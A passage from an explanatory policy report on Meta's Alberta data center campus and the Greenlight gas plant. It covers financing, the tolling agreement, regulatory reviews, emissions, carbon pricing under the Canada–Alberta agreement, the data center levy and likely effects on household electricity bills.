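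Pembina also wants the plant because it expects higher demand for gas to bring business to its pipelines and processing plants. Its profit forecast for Greenlight does not include that income.

### What it costs, and who pays for overruns

The owners estimate that construction will cost about C$4 billion. Interest during construction and other financing costs add C$600 million, for a total of C$4.6 billion, which Modern Power Systems reported as US$3.2 billion. Loans secured against the project will cover about 60% of the total (C$2.8 billion), and the owners will provide the other C$1.8 billion. The partners completed the financing at the same time as Morgan Stanley's purchase, according to Bennett Jones' *Morgan Stanley Infrastructure Partners Acquires a 47.5% Interest* (2026).

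Fixed-price contracts cover about 85% of the construction cost, or C$3.4 billion. They include one with Siemens Energy for the turbines and others with the Canadian builder Aecon and the Spanish engineering company Técnicas Reunidas, which will design and build the plant together. If labor or steel costs more than expected, these suppliers will generally have to absorb the difference. The other C$600 million could still rise, but a 30% overrun on it would add only C$180 million, less than 5% of the construction cost.

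The Siemens contract also fixes the delivery schedule, which may matter as much as fixing the price while turbines are scarce. If the plant were late, its owners would owe more interest on the loans while the plant earned little or nothing.

### The tolling agreement

Meta has agreed to pay for all 932 MW under a long-term tolling agreement. The term comes from milling, where farmers paid a toll to have their own grain ground. In the same way, Meta pays for the use of a plant that turns gas into electricity. It makes two kinds of payment:

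- Capacity payments cover the plant's availability. They repay the lenders and provide the owners' profit.
- Usage payments cover the fuel and the costs of operating and maintaining the plant.

Pembina Pipeline does not disclose the price or length of the agreement, but its profit forecast allows a rough estimate of the price. The company expects its share of the plant to earn about C$310 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation. If that is 47.5% of the total, the whole plant would earn about C$653 million. The usage payments roughly cover the operating costs, so most of the plant's earnings must come from capacity payments.

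At 90% of its maximum output, the plant would generate about 7.35 TWh a year. The capacity payments would then cost Meta about C$89 per MWh. Gas at C$2.50 per GJ would add about C$18, for a total of roughly C$107 per MWh before maintenance and carbon costs.

C$107 per MWh is a third more than the C$80 estimated earlier for power from a new plant. The earlier estimate assumed that investors would need 10% of their money back each year, but Greenlight's owners apparently expect about 14%. The higher price is the better guide to what a new plant charges a customer that needs power quickly.

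Meta bears the fuel risk. Its annual bill rises or falls by about C$52 million for each C$1 per GJ change in the price of gas, while the owners' profit stays the same.

An ordinary merchant plant loses money when the pool price is low. Greenlight's owners receive the capacity payments regardless of the pool price, so Meta bears that loss instead. If the pool price averaged C$40 per MWh, Meta would pay about C$67 per MWh more than the market price, or nearly C$500 million a year. In return, a shortage that pushed the pool price to several hundred dollars per MWh would barely affect what Meta pays for Greenlight's power.

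Meta also bears the risk of needing less electricity than the plant can supply. If it needed half as much, the capacity payments would be spread over half as many megawatt-hours, and the total cost would rise to about C$195 per MWh.

The owners keep the risks they can control. They have to finish the plant and, under a typical tolling agreement, would lose some capacity payments if it broke down too often. They also have to find new customers if the plant outlasts the agreement. Stantec assumes a life of 30 years, while the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada Provides Early Decision on Greenlight Electricity Centre Project* (2025) gives 40 years or more.

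Capital Power's contract, by contrast, commits a block of power from a fleet of plants and may leave the fuel risk with the seller.

Pickup also argues that a mix of energy sources would have offset some of the costs of gas, though he accepts that renewable energy alone could not have run a project like Greenlight, according to CP24's *Green light for Greenlight*. Under the tolling terms, however, once Meta has committed to the capacity payments, each MWh of wind power saves it only the fuel, about C$18 at the gas price assumed here. New wind farms generally need to charge much more than that. The financial case for a mix would be better if gas or carbon prices rose sharply, or if Meta could have ordered a smaller gas plant.

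### What the regulators examined

The Greenlight partners applied to the Alberta Utilities Commission in August 2025, and the commission approved the full 1,864 MW on 25 June 2026. The owners can therefore build the second half without the commission having to decide again whether a plant of that size belongs there, though they would still need a customer and financing.

The Alberta Utilities Commission (AUC) must decide whether a power plant is in the public interest, considering its social, economic and environmental effects. Its *Synapse Data Center Power Plant Project* (2026), a decision on a different plant, explains how. An application must first meet the AUC's information requirements and noise rules. The AUC then weighs the plant's public benefits against the harm to its neighbors and the province. It cannot approve or refuse the data center itself, but it can consider the combined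 effects of the plant and the data center.

Greenlight's developer had to submit evidence on noise, air quality, wetlands, soils and public consultation, along with a plan to pay for dismantling the plant. It proposed either setting aside cash each year or providing a bank guarantee that would grow by C$5.09 million every five years. After 30 years, the guarantee would reach about C$30.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the plant's first half.

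The Alberta Utilities Commission's public notice of the approval does not list objectors or conditions. The developer's consultation records contain few objections. In July 2023, the developer wrote to 37 landowners within 3 kilometers and received no replies, and about a dozen people came to its first open house. According to Stantec, one landowner worried about the plant's location relative to their farm, and the developer replied that it had chosen the industrial zone to reduce such conflicts. The zone's standard environmental conditions apply to the plant's provincial environmental approval, which is separate from the commission's.

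Participants in a federal review also questioned whether the developer had properly identified wetlands and areas of traditional Indigenous use, whether governments were providing enough oversight, and whether the plant would interfere with treaty rights. Greenlight Electricity Centre (2025) replied that the site was private industrial land, about 93% of it already disturbed, mostly by farming, and 6% wetland. It also reported that representatives of the Enoch Cree and Ermineskin Cree nations visited in August 2025 and had no concerns about the site at that time. The reply is fairly convincing about the site, but it says little about the cumulative effect of adding another large plant to the Heartland.

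Canadian law can require a full federal assessment for a new fossil-fuel plant of 200 MW or more. After a 52-day review, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada decided on 2 October 2025 that Greenlight did not need one, because existing laws would limit or address the effects within federal jurisdiction (*Notice of Early Decision with Reasons*, 2025).

Greenlight's location probably helped greatly to keep opposition low. In August 2026 the AUC refused Synapse's proposed 1,400 MW gas plant in the town of Olds, where more than 700 homes are within 800 meters of the site. About 1,500 people and groups had asked to take part in that case. The AUC found no compelling reason to put the plant so close to a community, and said the possibility of reducing noise and pollution did not make the location suitable.

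### The gap before 2030

Meta's campus should open one to two and a half years before Greenlight, though company spokesperson Stacey Yip said there was no exact timeline, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta data centre in Alberta to start up* (2026). Capital Power's 250 MW is the only supply under contract for this period.

Capital Power has agreed to provide 250 MW, which can cover the first halls if they draw no more than that. The company's

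 supply may not be enough if Meta installs its chips quickly. At 500 MW, Meta would need another 250 MW from the market or other suppliers, and at the 970 MW limit of the grid connection, it would need another 720 MW.

If Meta bought those 720 MW from the pool at a 90% load factor, it would buy about 5.7 TWh a year. At an average price of C$70 per MWh, that would cost about C$400 million a year, before transmission charges. Meta can afford that, but its purchases could raise the pool price.

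The county's mayor, Alanna Hnatiw, welcomed Greenlight as a way to support growth "without increasing demand on Alberta's electricity grid". That may be largely true of the first gigawatt after 2030 but, because of the gap, not before.

### More contracted power than the first gigawatt needs

Once Greenlight opens, Meta will have contracts for

932 MW + 250 MW = 1,182 MW.

That is 212 MW more than the campus's 970 MW grid allocation, but it does not exceed the AESO's limit, because power supplied directly by Greenlight does not count toward the allocation.

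The table shows how the contracts would work at different levels of demand, assuming Greenlight's units run at full output unless they are shut down.

| Situation | Campus draw | Greenlight | Capital Power | Other grid power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Greenlight opens, partly filled | 500 MW | 0 | 250 MW | 250 MW |
| Before Greenlight opens, at the grid limit | 970 MW | 0 | 250 MW | 720 MW |
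| Greenlight running | 1,000 MW | 932 MW | 68 MW | 0 |
| One Greenlight unit shut down | 1,000 MW | 466 MW | 250 MW | 284 MW |
| Both units shut down | 1,000 MW | 0 | 250 MW | 720 MW, leaving 30 MW unmet |
| Full build-out, Greenlight running | 1,800 MW | 932 MW | 250 MW | 618 MW |
| Full build-out, one unit shut down | 1,800 MW | 466 MW | 250 MW | 720 MW, leaving 364 MW unmet |

With a 1,000 MW campus and both units running, Meta would need only 68 MW of Capital Power's block, leaving 182 MW to spare. Pembina calls Greenlight a dedicated plant for the campus, and Avik Dey of Capital Power has said that no single source will supply the site. Neither statement explains the size of the surplus.

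The surplus is most likely meant as backup. Every gas plant has to shut down for maintenance, and losing one unit would turn the surplus into a shortfall of 284 MW. The grid connection could fill that gap, and Capital Power's contract would fix the price of part of the replacement power. Meta may also be buying ahead for a larger campus. The two contracts would cover less than two-thirds of a 1,800 MW load.

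The companies have not said whether Meta may sell electricity it does not need, or who would keep the proceeds. A preliminary wiring diagram in the developer's 2025 application shows lines from the plant's switchyard to both the data center and AltaLink's network. The application describes the plant as supplying both the province and data centers, and Varcoe quotes similar wording from the AUC's decision. Greenlight could therefore be physically able to export power, but the 2026 announcements describe its output as dedicated to Meta.

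A second 932 MW phase could supply the rest of the power the full campus needs when all the units are running. Pembina and its partners are working on one, but they may offer it to a different customer. Under Greenlight's application, construction of that phase would start in the third quarter of 2027, a year after the first. By July 2026, the owners had not announced an investment decision or a buyer for it.

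## The plant's emissions and the Ottawa–Alberta energy agreement

At full output, the first half of the Greenlight plant would emit about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year, roughly a tenth of what Alberta's electricity sector emits. Federal regulations would have required a plant like this to cut its emissions by 70% to 80% from 2035. Ottawa suspended those regulations in Alberta seven months before Greenlight's owners committed their money.

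### Estimating the CO2 from the gas

Pembina Pipeline's estimate of 150 million cubic feet of gas a day equals 158,250 gigajoules (GJ). Over a year at full output:

Gas: 158,250 GJ × 365 = 57.8 million GJ

CO2: 57.8 million GJ × 52 kg per GJ = 3.0 million tonnes.

The 52 kg per GJ figure is the CO2 the developer reported to the federal government divided by the fuel use in its AUC application. Pipeline gas typically releases about 50 kg per GJ, which would give 2.9 million tonnes.

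The plant's developer, Greenlight Electricity Centre (2025), put emissions at 5.68 million tonnes a year for all 1,864 MW, or 2.84 million for the half now under construction. The gap between 2.84 and 3.0 million comes from different estimates of gas use. The maximum fuel use that Stantec gave the AUC works out to about 148,600 GJ a day for 932 MW, 6% less than Pembina Pipeline's estimate. If the plant averages 90% of its maximum output, this half would emit between 2.6 and 2.7 million tonnes a year.

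These figures cover only what leaves the plant's stacks. They exclude the CO2 and leaked methane from producing the gas and moving it through pipelines. The developer expects construction to cause about 51,000 tonnes of emissions, which the full plant would match in just over three days.

The stacks will also pollute the local air. If the first two units ran continuously for a year at the rates in Stantec's application, they would emit about 810 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 300 tonnes of fine particles.

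### How much the plant adds to Alberta's total

The Pembina Institute also puts the plant's emissions at 3 million tonnes, which it says equals 10% of Alberta's electricity emissions. That implies the sector emits about 30 million tonnes. Alberta as a whole emitted 263 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023, so the plant's emissions would equal about 1.1% of the province's total and 0.4% of Canada's.

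The plant's share of the electricity sector's emissions could be higher by 2030 if the rest of the sector keeps getting cleaner. Former coal plants that now burn gas are running less each year, according to Foundation Economics' *2025 Alberta TIER Compliance Results* (2026).

In its 2025 filing, the developer argued that Greenlight would most likely displace these older, less efficient plants megawatt for megawatt, reducing the province's gas use. That was plausible for a plant selling to the whole province, but it is much less convincing now that Greenlight will supply a new customer, because the older plants will still have to serve their existing customers.

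A better argument for Greenlight is that the campus would otherwise need more power from Alberta's grid. The grid gets 60% of its electricity from gas, and its emissions per unit of electricity are almost five times the national average, as Benefits and Pensions Monitor noted. Greenlight emits less than older gas plants would if they powered the same campus, but building the campus in Quebec or Manitoba, where most electricity comes from hydro dams, would avoid nearly all of the plant's 3 million tonnes of emissions.

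The campus will also cause emissions before Greenlight opens. If it drew an average of 450 MW in 2029, and existing gas plants emitting 0.45 tonnes per MWh met that extra demand, they would emit about 1.8 million tonnes that year to supply it.

### What matching with clean energy means

Meta promises to match the campus's electricity use with "100% clean and renewable energy". A company can do this in two main ways.

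One is to buy certificates. When a wind farm generates a megawatt-hour, its owner can sell the electricity to the grid and separately sell a certificate showing that it came from wind. The buyer then retires the certificate in a registry so that nobody else can claim the same megawatt-hour.

The other is a long-term power purchase agreement, which usually includes the certificates. The wind farm often sells the electricity to the pool rather than delivering it to the buyer. One company then pays the other the difference between the pool price and an agreed price, much as Meta and Capital Power might do. The steady income can persuade a bank to lend the money to build the wind farm.

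At a 90% load factor, a 1,000 MW campus uses about 7.9 TWh a year. If wind turbines average 35% of their maximum output, matching that would take

7,900,000 MWh ÷ (8,760 h × 0.35) = about 2,600 MW of turbines.

Those turbines might produce 2,000 MW on a windy night, twice what the campus needs, and almost nothing on a still January evening, when the campus would run on gas. Over the year, they could still generate exactly as much electricity as the campus uses. Yearly matching therefore shows that Meta has paid for enough clean energy, but not what powered the campus in any given hour. Data Center Frontier similarly notes that renewable purchases offset electricity use in the accounts without making the gas plant carbon-free.

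Matching can still reduce emissions, depending on what Meta buys:

- A new wind farm in Alberta mostly replaces power from gas plants. At 0.4 tonnes avoided per MWh, 7.9 TWh would avoid about 3.2 million tonnes a year, slightly more than Greenlight emits.
- The same amount of wind power in Quebec would avoid very little, because hydro already supplies most of that grid.
- Certificates from a wind farm that opened ten years ago would probably change nothing, since it would have produced the power anyway.

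When Meta announced the campus, it did not name a wind farm, solar farm or supplier, or say whether the clean energy would come from Alberta or even from Canada.

### The critics' case and Meta's

David Pickup of the Pembina Institute objects mainly to Alberta's policy. In *'I hate it'*, he told Daily Hive that the province designed its energy market to "structurally lock in demand for natural gas above all other options". His institute says the AESO's process for data centers with their own generation accepts only gas plants. Developers in Texas and Minnesota are considering wind, solar and batteries, with gas and the grid as backup. The institute also thinks data centers could move less urgent computing to other times of day and use batteries when demand is high.

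Meta argues that it pays the full cost of its energy, funds new generation and grid equipment, and makes the same matching promise for all its data centers. It does not claim the plant itself will be clean.

The critics are right that matching, including through certificates, does not reduce the plant's own emissions. A mix like the one Pickup wants would, because Greenlight would burn less gas. But if Meta signs long-term contracts for new wind farms in Alberta, it could avoid about as much CO2 elsewhere in the province as the plant emits. Outsiders cannot judge how much the promise would cut emissions until Meta names the projects.

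### The memorandum of November 2025

Prime Minister Mark Carney and Premier Danielle Smith signed a memorandum of understanding on energy on 27 November 2025. Ottawa offered support for a new oil pipeline to the Pacific coast and relief from several climate rules. In return, Alberta agreed to a stronger carbon price and to back Pathways, a very large carbon capture project for the oil sands.

The most important clause for Greenlight immediately suspended the Clean Electricity Regulations in Alberta. From 2035, these federal rules would limit a power plant to 65 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per gigawatt-hour (GWh), plus up to 35 tonnes that its owner could cover with offset credits. The developer expects Greenlight to emit 348 tonnes per GWh.

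To comply at full output, the owners would have to capture 81% of the plant's emissions, or 71% if they used the maximum offsets. Otherwise the plant would have to run far less, which would not suit a customer that needs power around the clock. After 2050 the limit would fall to zero, though offsets could cover up to 42 tonnes per GWh. A plant that opened in 2030 would still have about ten years of its planned life left at that point.

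The suspension of the regulations removed a serious risk for investors. In the article *Canada*, written for the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, Woodhead (2025) expected it to speed up data center projects. It probably made Greenlight easier to finance, although the developer had applied for its permits months before the suspension.

In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the two governments also set a goal of building "thousands of megawatts of AI computing power", with a large portion for a sovereign cloud serving Canada and its allies. Meta's campus advances the goal of more computing power but not the goal of a sovereign cloud. Alberta promised a policy to attract data centers by 1 July 2026, including incentives for Canadian sovereign computing, and Ottawa was to give feedback on it. The governments also wanted larger power lines to British Columbia and Saskatchewan,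 partly to bring low-carbon electricity to data centers.

In another clause, Ottawa agreed to remove some of the "greenwashing" provisions from the Competition Act, and it had done so by May 2026. Critics may now have fewer legal grounds for challenging companies' environmental claims, including promises like Meta's.

### What the two governments have agreed since

The memorandum set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for a deal on carbon pricing. Carney and Smith signed an implementation agreement six weeks late, on 15 May. By then the governments had also reached a cooperation agreement on environmental assessments and an agreement in principle on methane.

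The implementation agreement keeps the Clean Electricity Regulations on hold while the courts decide whether they are constitutional. If the courts strike them down, Ottawa will repeal them. If the courts uphold them, the governments will negotiate a deal to stand them down in Alberta, according to the text from the Prime Minister of Canada. Greenlight is therefore unlikely to face the 65-tonne limit unless the agreement breaks down or a future government abandons it.

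Carbon pricing is meant to limit emissions instead. Alberta runs its own system for large emitters, called Technology Innovation and Emissions Reduction (TIER). Companies can pay the province a headline price for each tonne they owe, or buy credits from cleaner companies on a market for less.

The credits have become cheap. In May, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) put their price at C$40 a tonne, compared with a federal headline price of C$110, and blamed the low price on an oversupply. Mondaq's *Implementation of the Canada Alberta MOU* reported prices as low as C$20.

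Under the new agreement, Alberta's headline carbon price rises from C$95 in 2026 to C$115 in 2030 and C$140 in 2040. The previous federal schedule would have reached C$170 in 2030. From 2030, Alberta will also set a minimum price for credits, starting at C$60 and reaching C$110 in 2040.

The minimum is weaker than the one in the memorandum, under which the system was to "ramp up to a minimum effective credit price of $130/tonne". In the later agreement, C$130 is a target for the market price in 2040, and the binding minimum stays below that level.

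A Canadian Climate Institute study concluded that the deal would do little to reduce Canada's emissions (The Canadian Press, *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions*, 2026). The governments can fairly reply that C$170 meant little while credits sold for C$40 or less, and that a C$60 minimum would be an improvement. But traders have not yet shown much confidence in the deal. Credit prices fell again in August, according to Foundation Economics, which estimates that about 60 million tonnes of credits remain unused, nearly four times the 15.9 million tonnes companies owed for 2025. Companies may also trade credits that predate the minimum-price regulation for less than the minimum until those credits expire.

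### What the carbon price could cost Greenlight

Greenlight must take part in TIER because it will emit far more than the system's threshold of 100,000 tonnes a year. But its operator will pay for only a small part of its CO2. The charge works like this:

1. Alberta sets a benchmark for electricity, an amount of CO2 per MWh that every power plant may emit for free. In 2026 it is about 0.34 tonnes.
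2. A plant that emits more than the benchmark owes the difference. Its operator can pay the headline price or cover part of the debt with credits.
3. A plant that emits less earns credits, which its operator can sell.

Greenlight's expected emissions of 0.348 tonnes per MWh are slightly above the 2026 benchmark. The implementation agreement lowers the benchmark by 1% a year from 2027. The table is based on the assumptions that each cut applies to the previous year's benchmark and that the plant's emissions stay the same.

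| Year | Benchmark, tonnes per MWh | Greenlight's excess, tonnes per MWh | Cost per MWh at the minimum credit price | Cost per MWh at the headline price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.327 | 0.021 | C$1.30 | C$2.40 |
| 2035 | 0.311 | 0.037 | C$3.00 | C$4.80 |
| 2040 | 0.296 | 0.052 | C$5.70 | C$7.30 |

In 2030 the charge would add about 1% to 2% to the rough estimate of C$107 per MWh for Greenlight's power. Over a year at 90% output, it would total C$9 million to C$18 million. Alberta limits how much of a debt an operator can cover with credits, so the real cost should fall between the two columns, or a little lower if the operator uses old credits that cost less than the minimum.

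The 2030 charge is sensitive to small changes in the plant's efficiency. Pembina Pipeline's higher gas estimate implies emissions of 0.368 tonnes per MWh, which would nearly double the charge to C$4.70 per MWh at the headline price. If the operator had to pay for every tonne, the cost would be about C$40 per MWh.

The new agreement also makes the charge lower than it would have been. With a headline price of C$170 and the benchmark still falling by 2% a year, Greenlight would have owed about C$6 per MWh in 2030.

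Meta will probably pay the charge, because tolling agreements usually treat carbon costs like fuel costs. The companies have not published that part of the terms, so the owners may have kept some of the cost. If Meta does pay, a higher carbon price would give the owners little reason of their own to reduce emissions.

### Carbon capture remains an option

Greenlight's owners have not committed to carbon capture. In its federal filing, the developer said the plant's layout could leave room for the equipment and that it would decide later based on market conditions and the law. It named the Clean Electricity Regulations as one of the laws that might require capture, but those regulations are now on hold.

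The captured CO2 would also need to be transported and stored. When Pembina Pipeline joined the Greenlight project, an executive said that the Alberta Carbon Grid, a proposed CO2 transport and storage network, "may provide a future emissions reduction solution", according to the BOE Report.

That leaves the carbon price as the main incentive. Each tonne captured in 2030 would be worth between C$60 and C$115 in credits to sell and avoided charges. That may be too little to make capture economic. Capital Power abandoned a C$2.4 billion capture project at its Genesee gas-fired power station in 2024 because it was not economic, when the federal carbon price was still scheduled to reach C$170 a tonne.

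Ottawa and Alberta plan to guarantee future carbon credit prices for some projects. If the market price falls below the guaranteed price, the governments will pay the difference. The guarantees will cover up to 75 million tonnes between 2030 and 2040, and each government will pay at most C$600 million. Their combined maximum of C$1.2 billion, spread over all 75 million tonnes, is only C$16 a tonne.

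The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group, warned that the guarantees and other new incentives could shift more of the risk to taxpayers without fixing the weak revenues and volatile operating costs of carbon capture projects (Brezden, 2026, *New Canada-Alberta Carbon Capture Incentives Could Shift More Financial Risk to Taxpayers*).

The developer also had to explain how the plant could reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Besides carbon capture, it listed burning some renewable gas, hydrogen or biomass, and buying offsets. It did not commit to any of these options.

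### No full environmental assessment

Neither level of government put the plant through a full environmental assessment. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada ended its review early, relying on existing laws. The three it named protect migratory birds, water and historical sites. None of those three limits greenhouse gases, and the agency did not discuss the plant's CO2 in its published reasons.

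That omission reflects the limits of federal power. The Environmental Law Centre, an Alberta charity, explains that a project can face a federal assessment only if it affects a matter under federal jurisdiction, such as fish, migratory birds or Indigenous peoples.

Alberta requires an assessment for power plants of 100 MW or more only if they burn a fuel other than gas. A provincial official can still order one for a gas plant. Greenlight's owners had all their major approvals by July 2026, which suggests that no official ordered one.

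Alberta's list of activities that need environmental approval does not include data centers themselves, so a campus comes under the rules only through related activities, such as disturbing a wetland or generating power. In 2026, the province excused two other large projects, Wonder Valley and Synapse, from assessments. The Environmental Law Centre wants Alberta to add data centers to the list and assess their effects on land, water and air.

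The charity's argument is strongest for projects like Meta's, where the power plant and the data center depend on each other but have different owners and need different permits. A joint assessment could have examined the plant's emissions alongside Meta's clean-energy promise, and the province could have asked which purchases would back that promise.

Federal reviews of future plants may become rarer. In November 2026, the federal government decided not to appeal an Alberta court ruling that parts of the Impact Assessment Act are unconstitutional (The Canadian Press, *Feds Won't Appeal Alberta Court Ruling That Impact Assessment Act Is Unconstitutional*, 2026). Greenlight's second phase would not have needed a new review anyway, because the agency's 2025 decision covered all 1,864 MW.

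## Taxes, fees, jobs and electricity bills

The Government of Alberta expects Meta's campus to bring Albertans about C$250 million a year through royalties, taxes, levies and transmission fees. It has not published a breakdown, but it separately puts Meta's transmission fees at C$196.8 million, which leaves about C$53 million for everything else. Sturgeon County's mayor, Alanna Hnatiw, expects at least C$40 million a year in property tax. *Footing the Bill*, a Pembina Institute backgrounder (Noel and Pickup, 2026), treats that sum as part of the C$250 million.

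| Part of the C$250 million | C$ million a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission fees | 196.8 | 79% |
| Property tax | 40.0 | 16% |
| Left for gas royalties, the data center levy and corporate income tax | 13.2 | 5% |

The Government of Alberta argues in *Who benefits from data centre development?* that revenue on this scale helps pay for healthcare, education and public safety. But most of the money is transmission fees, which go to the AESO to pay for the grid. These fees reduce what other customers owe, but the province cannot spend them on those services.

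Gas royalties alone could account for the remaining C$13.2 million. At C$2.50 per gigajoule, the gas that Greenlight burns in a year at full output would be worth about C$144 million. Alberta's royalty rates vary, but a 5% rate would raise about C$7 million and a 10% rate about C$14 million. Producers would have sold some of that gas to other buyers anyway, so not all of the royalty would be new income.

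The fees and royalties would also probably come in different years. The fee estimate assumes that Meta uses nearly all of its grid connection, which is likely only before Greenlight opens, while the royalties on Greenlight's gas start only after it opens. A campus of close to 1,800 MW could produce both at once, but Meta has set no date for building one that large.

### How the province estimated the transmission fees

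The province used the AESO's 2026 bill calculator. It assumed that Meta would use its full grid allocation of 970 MW at a 90% load factor:

970 MW × 8,760 h × 0.9 = 7,647,480 MWh

C$196.8 million ÷ 7,647,480 MWh = about C$25.70 per MWh.

This is the cost of using the grid, on top of the price of the electricity. The calculation also depends on an assumed pool price, presumably because part of the fee pays for reserves, which cost more when electricity prices are higher.

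Other customers benefit because the cost of the existing lines hardly changes when Meta connects. The AESO's wires cost C$2,027.9 million in 2025. If Meta had paid C$196.8 million of that, everyone else would have owed C$1,831.1 million, or 9.7% less. The province promises a smaller cut of "up to 6%". It does not explain the difference, but some of Meta's fee will go to reserves, and the wires may cost more by 2028.

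The savings come from the fees Meta pays for using the public grid. The July announcement wrongly attributed them to Meta's bringing its own generation. Macpherson also questioned the link to Greenlight, since Meta's data center will need all of the plant's power.

### What a 6% cut is worth to a household

The 6% applies only to the transmission line on the bill, as the province acknowledges in Government of Alberta's *Will my power bill go up?*. Noel and Pickup put the average household's electricity bill at about C$1,700 in 2025, of which 18% was transmission:

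C$1,700 × 0.18 × 0.06 = about C$18 a year.

That is C$1.50 a month, or about 1% of the whole bill. Alberta has roughly 1.7 million households, so together they would save about C$31 million a year. Most of the benefit from Meta's fees would go to businesses and industry, which use most of the province's electricity.

Noel and Pickup estimate larger savings in the first years than the province does. They expect households to save up to C$29 before Greenlight opens, which is nearly 10% of the transmission charge and close to the result of the simple calculation above, but their average for 2027 to 2031 is only C$13.

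The saving should shrink after 2030 because Meta will need less electricity from the grid. If it took a tenth of its electricity from the grid and still paid C$25.70 per MWh, its fees would fall to about C$20 million a year. The actual fees will probably be well above that because of charges for keeping the large connection available.

### The pool price before Greenlight opens

A small increase in the price of electricity would cancel the C$18 saving. A home that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month, a common assumption for Alberta, uses 7.2 MWh a year, so an increase of C$2.50 per MWh in its energy price would add C$18 to its annual bill.

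| Increase in the energy price | Added energy cost | Change in the yearly bill after an C$18 saving |
|---|---|---|
| C$2.50 per MWh | C$18 | 0 |
| C$10 per MWh | C$72 | +C$54 |
| C$30 per MWh | C$216 | +C$198 |
| C$60 per MWh | C$432 | +C$414 |

The table assumes that retailers pass on the whole increase, which they do slowly. Households buy from retailers, and many have fixed-price contracts.

The AESO expects demand from new large loads to raise the wholesale pool price, which should then attract new plants and bring prices down again, according to a statement carried by CTV News' *Meta data centre could drive up Albertans’ power bills*. The AESO gave no figures. The province said in its July announcement that the AESO's analysis behind the 1,200 MW limit ensured new connections would not "negatively affect ratepayers". That analysis tested whether Alberta would have enough power on a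 cold winter evening, not what the power would cost.

The power generators Capital Power and TransAlta predict pool prices of as much as C$100 per MWh in the next couple of years as data centers add demand, according to Noel and Pickup, who cite the *National Observer*. That is more than triple the average for the first part of 2026. Forward prices published by the Market Surveillance Administrator and the pipeline company TC Energy also rise over the coming years. These forecasts cover the whole market, so they do not isolate Meta's effect. The two generators also have an interest in telling investors that prices will recover.

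Noel and Pickup try to isolate the campus's effect on household bills by comparing bills with and without it from 2027 to 2031, changing only the energy and transmission charges. They find that energy costs rise by an average of C$282 to C$477 per household per year, depending on how often the campus runs during hours of peak demand. After the transmission savings, the net increase is C$267 to C$462, or 15% to 25% of the bill.

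The top of that range looks too high. For a home using 7.2 MWh a year, the range implies an average increase of C$39 to C$66 per MWh over five years. But the campus will not draw power until the second half of 2028. If the whole increase came in the three and a half years after that, it would be C$56 to C$95 per MWh. The generators' forecast implies an increase of roughly C$70 from all causes, so Meta would have to account for most or all of it. Retailers could spread the increase out by raising their rates before then, but Noel and Pickup do not give the pool prices behind their result.

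A smaller increase of C$10 to C$30 per MWh while the campus relies on the grid seems plausible, and would still cost the typical household four to twelve times what it saved on transmission. Alberta's prices change sharply with supply and demand. The average pool price fell from C$162 per MWh in 2022 to C$63 in 2024, mainly because new gas and wind plants opened.

### The province's reply

Alberta's ministry of affordability and utilities accused the Pembina Institute of fearmongering. The ministry told CTV News that the institute's analysis ignored the market's ability to attract new power generation, and that every Albertan can get a default rate fixed for two years, with a cap on increases.

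The fixed rate protects households from higher prices over a month or a winter. It protects them less over two years, because the next fixed rate will reflect what retailers expect to pay. David Pickup made the same point in response. New generation would have to arrive between 2028 and 2030 to help, and developers are still waiting in line for gas turbines.

Premier Danielle Smith says the AESO will use surplus energy to supply Meta until Greenlight starts, according to CFJC Today. Alberta does have a surplus, but that surplus is also why prices are low. In its explanation of power bills, the province makes the better argument that low prices have made some plants unprofitable and led their owners to consider taking them offline. If those plants would have closed without Meta, prices would have risen anyway, and Meta would be responsible for only part of the increase.

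Evidence from the United States supports critics who say data centers will raise electricity prices. In *Alberta's Electricity Deregulation and Data Centre Gamble* (Perspectives Journal, 2026), Edgardo Sepulveda cites new research that data centers raise prices most among privately owned utilities in deregulated regions, which he considers the closest match to Alberta. The comparison is less useful for predicting the size of the increase, which depends a lot on how quickly new power plants open, and Meta's campus comes with its own plant.

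Some of the sharpest objections have come from the electricity industry. EPCOR, which sells power to households, wrote that letting large users start before their own plants are ready would "almost certainly increase electricity prices". EPCOR was objecting to the AESO's proposed rules for later data centers, but Meta's campus will start the same way. Another retailer, Direct Energy Marketing, reported that the AESO had not considered affordability when it set the limit on these early connections.

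In a statement quoted by Pixel Envy's *Blaming Data Centres, Alberta Electricity Industry Expects Tripling of Power Prices*, Meta says it pays the full cost of its energy "so consumers aren't negatively impacted". But even if Meta pays the market price for every megawatt-hour, its demand can raise that price for everyone else.

### Prices after 2030

The pressure should ease once Greenlight is running, because a 1,000 MW campus would then need little power from the grid except when one of the plant's units was down. If Meta expanded the campus to 1,800 MW without another dedicated plant, its normal draw from the grid would rise to about 870 MW, nearly as much as before Greenlight opened.

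Naheed Nenshi, who leads the opposition New Democrats, accepts that the 6% cut is probably real. But he objects that Smith also wants data centers to raise the price of natural gas, which would make electricity and heating more expensive. An increase of C$1 per gigajoule would add about C$7 per MWh to a gas plant's fuel cost, or C$50 a year to a typical home's electricity bill. A house that burns 100 gigajoules a year for heat would pay another C$100. Greenlight alone is unlikely to raise the gas price that much, but a series of similar plants might.

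### How the data center levy works

The levy applies to data centers with a capacity of 75 MW or more. An owner cannot avoid it by splitting a large project into smaller ones, because the law combines the capacity of data centers under common control. The levy covers servers, networking equipment, racks and the cooling parts inside them, but not land or buildings.

The usual description, "up to 2% on the value of computing equipment", makes it sound larger than it is. Under the formula in Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025), the operator multiplies the original cost of its equipment by 45%, or by 15% once the equipment is more than three years old, and then applies the rate. A company with C$1 billion of new servers would pay

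C$1 billion × 45% × 2% = C$9 million,

which is 0.9% of what the servers cost. For older servers it would pay C$3 million.

The rate depends on where the electricity comes from:

- 2% for power from existing plants on the grid;
- 1% for power that comes through the grid from new generating capacity built for the data center;
- 0% for power that does not come from the grid.

The operator takes the average, weighted by how much electricity it received from each source during the year.

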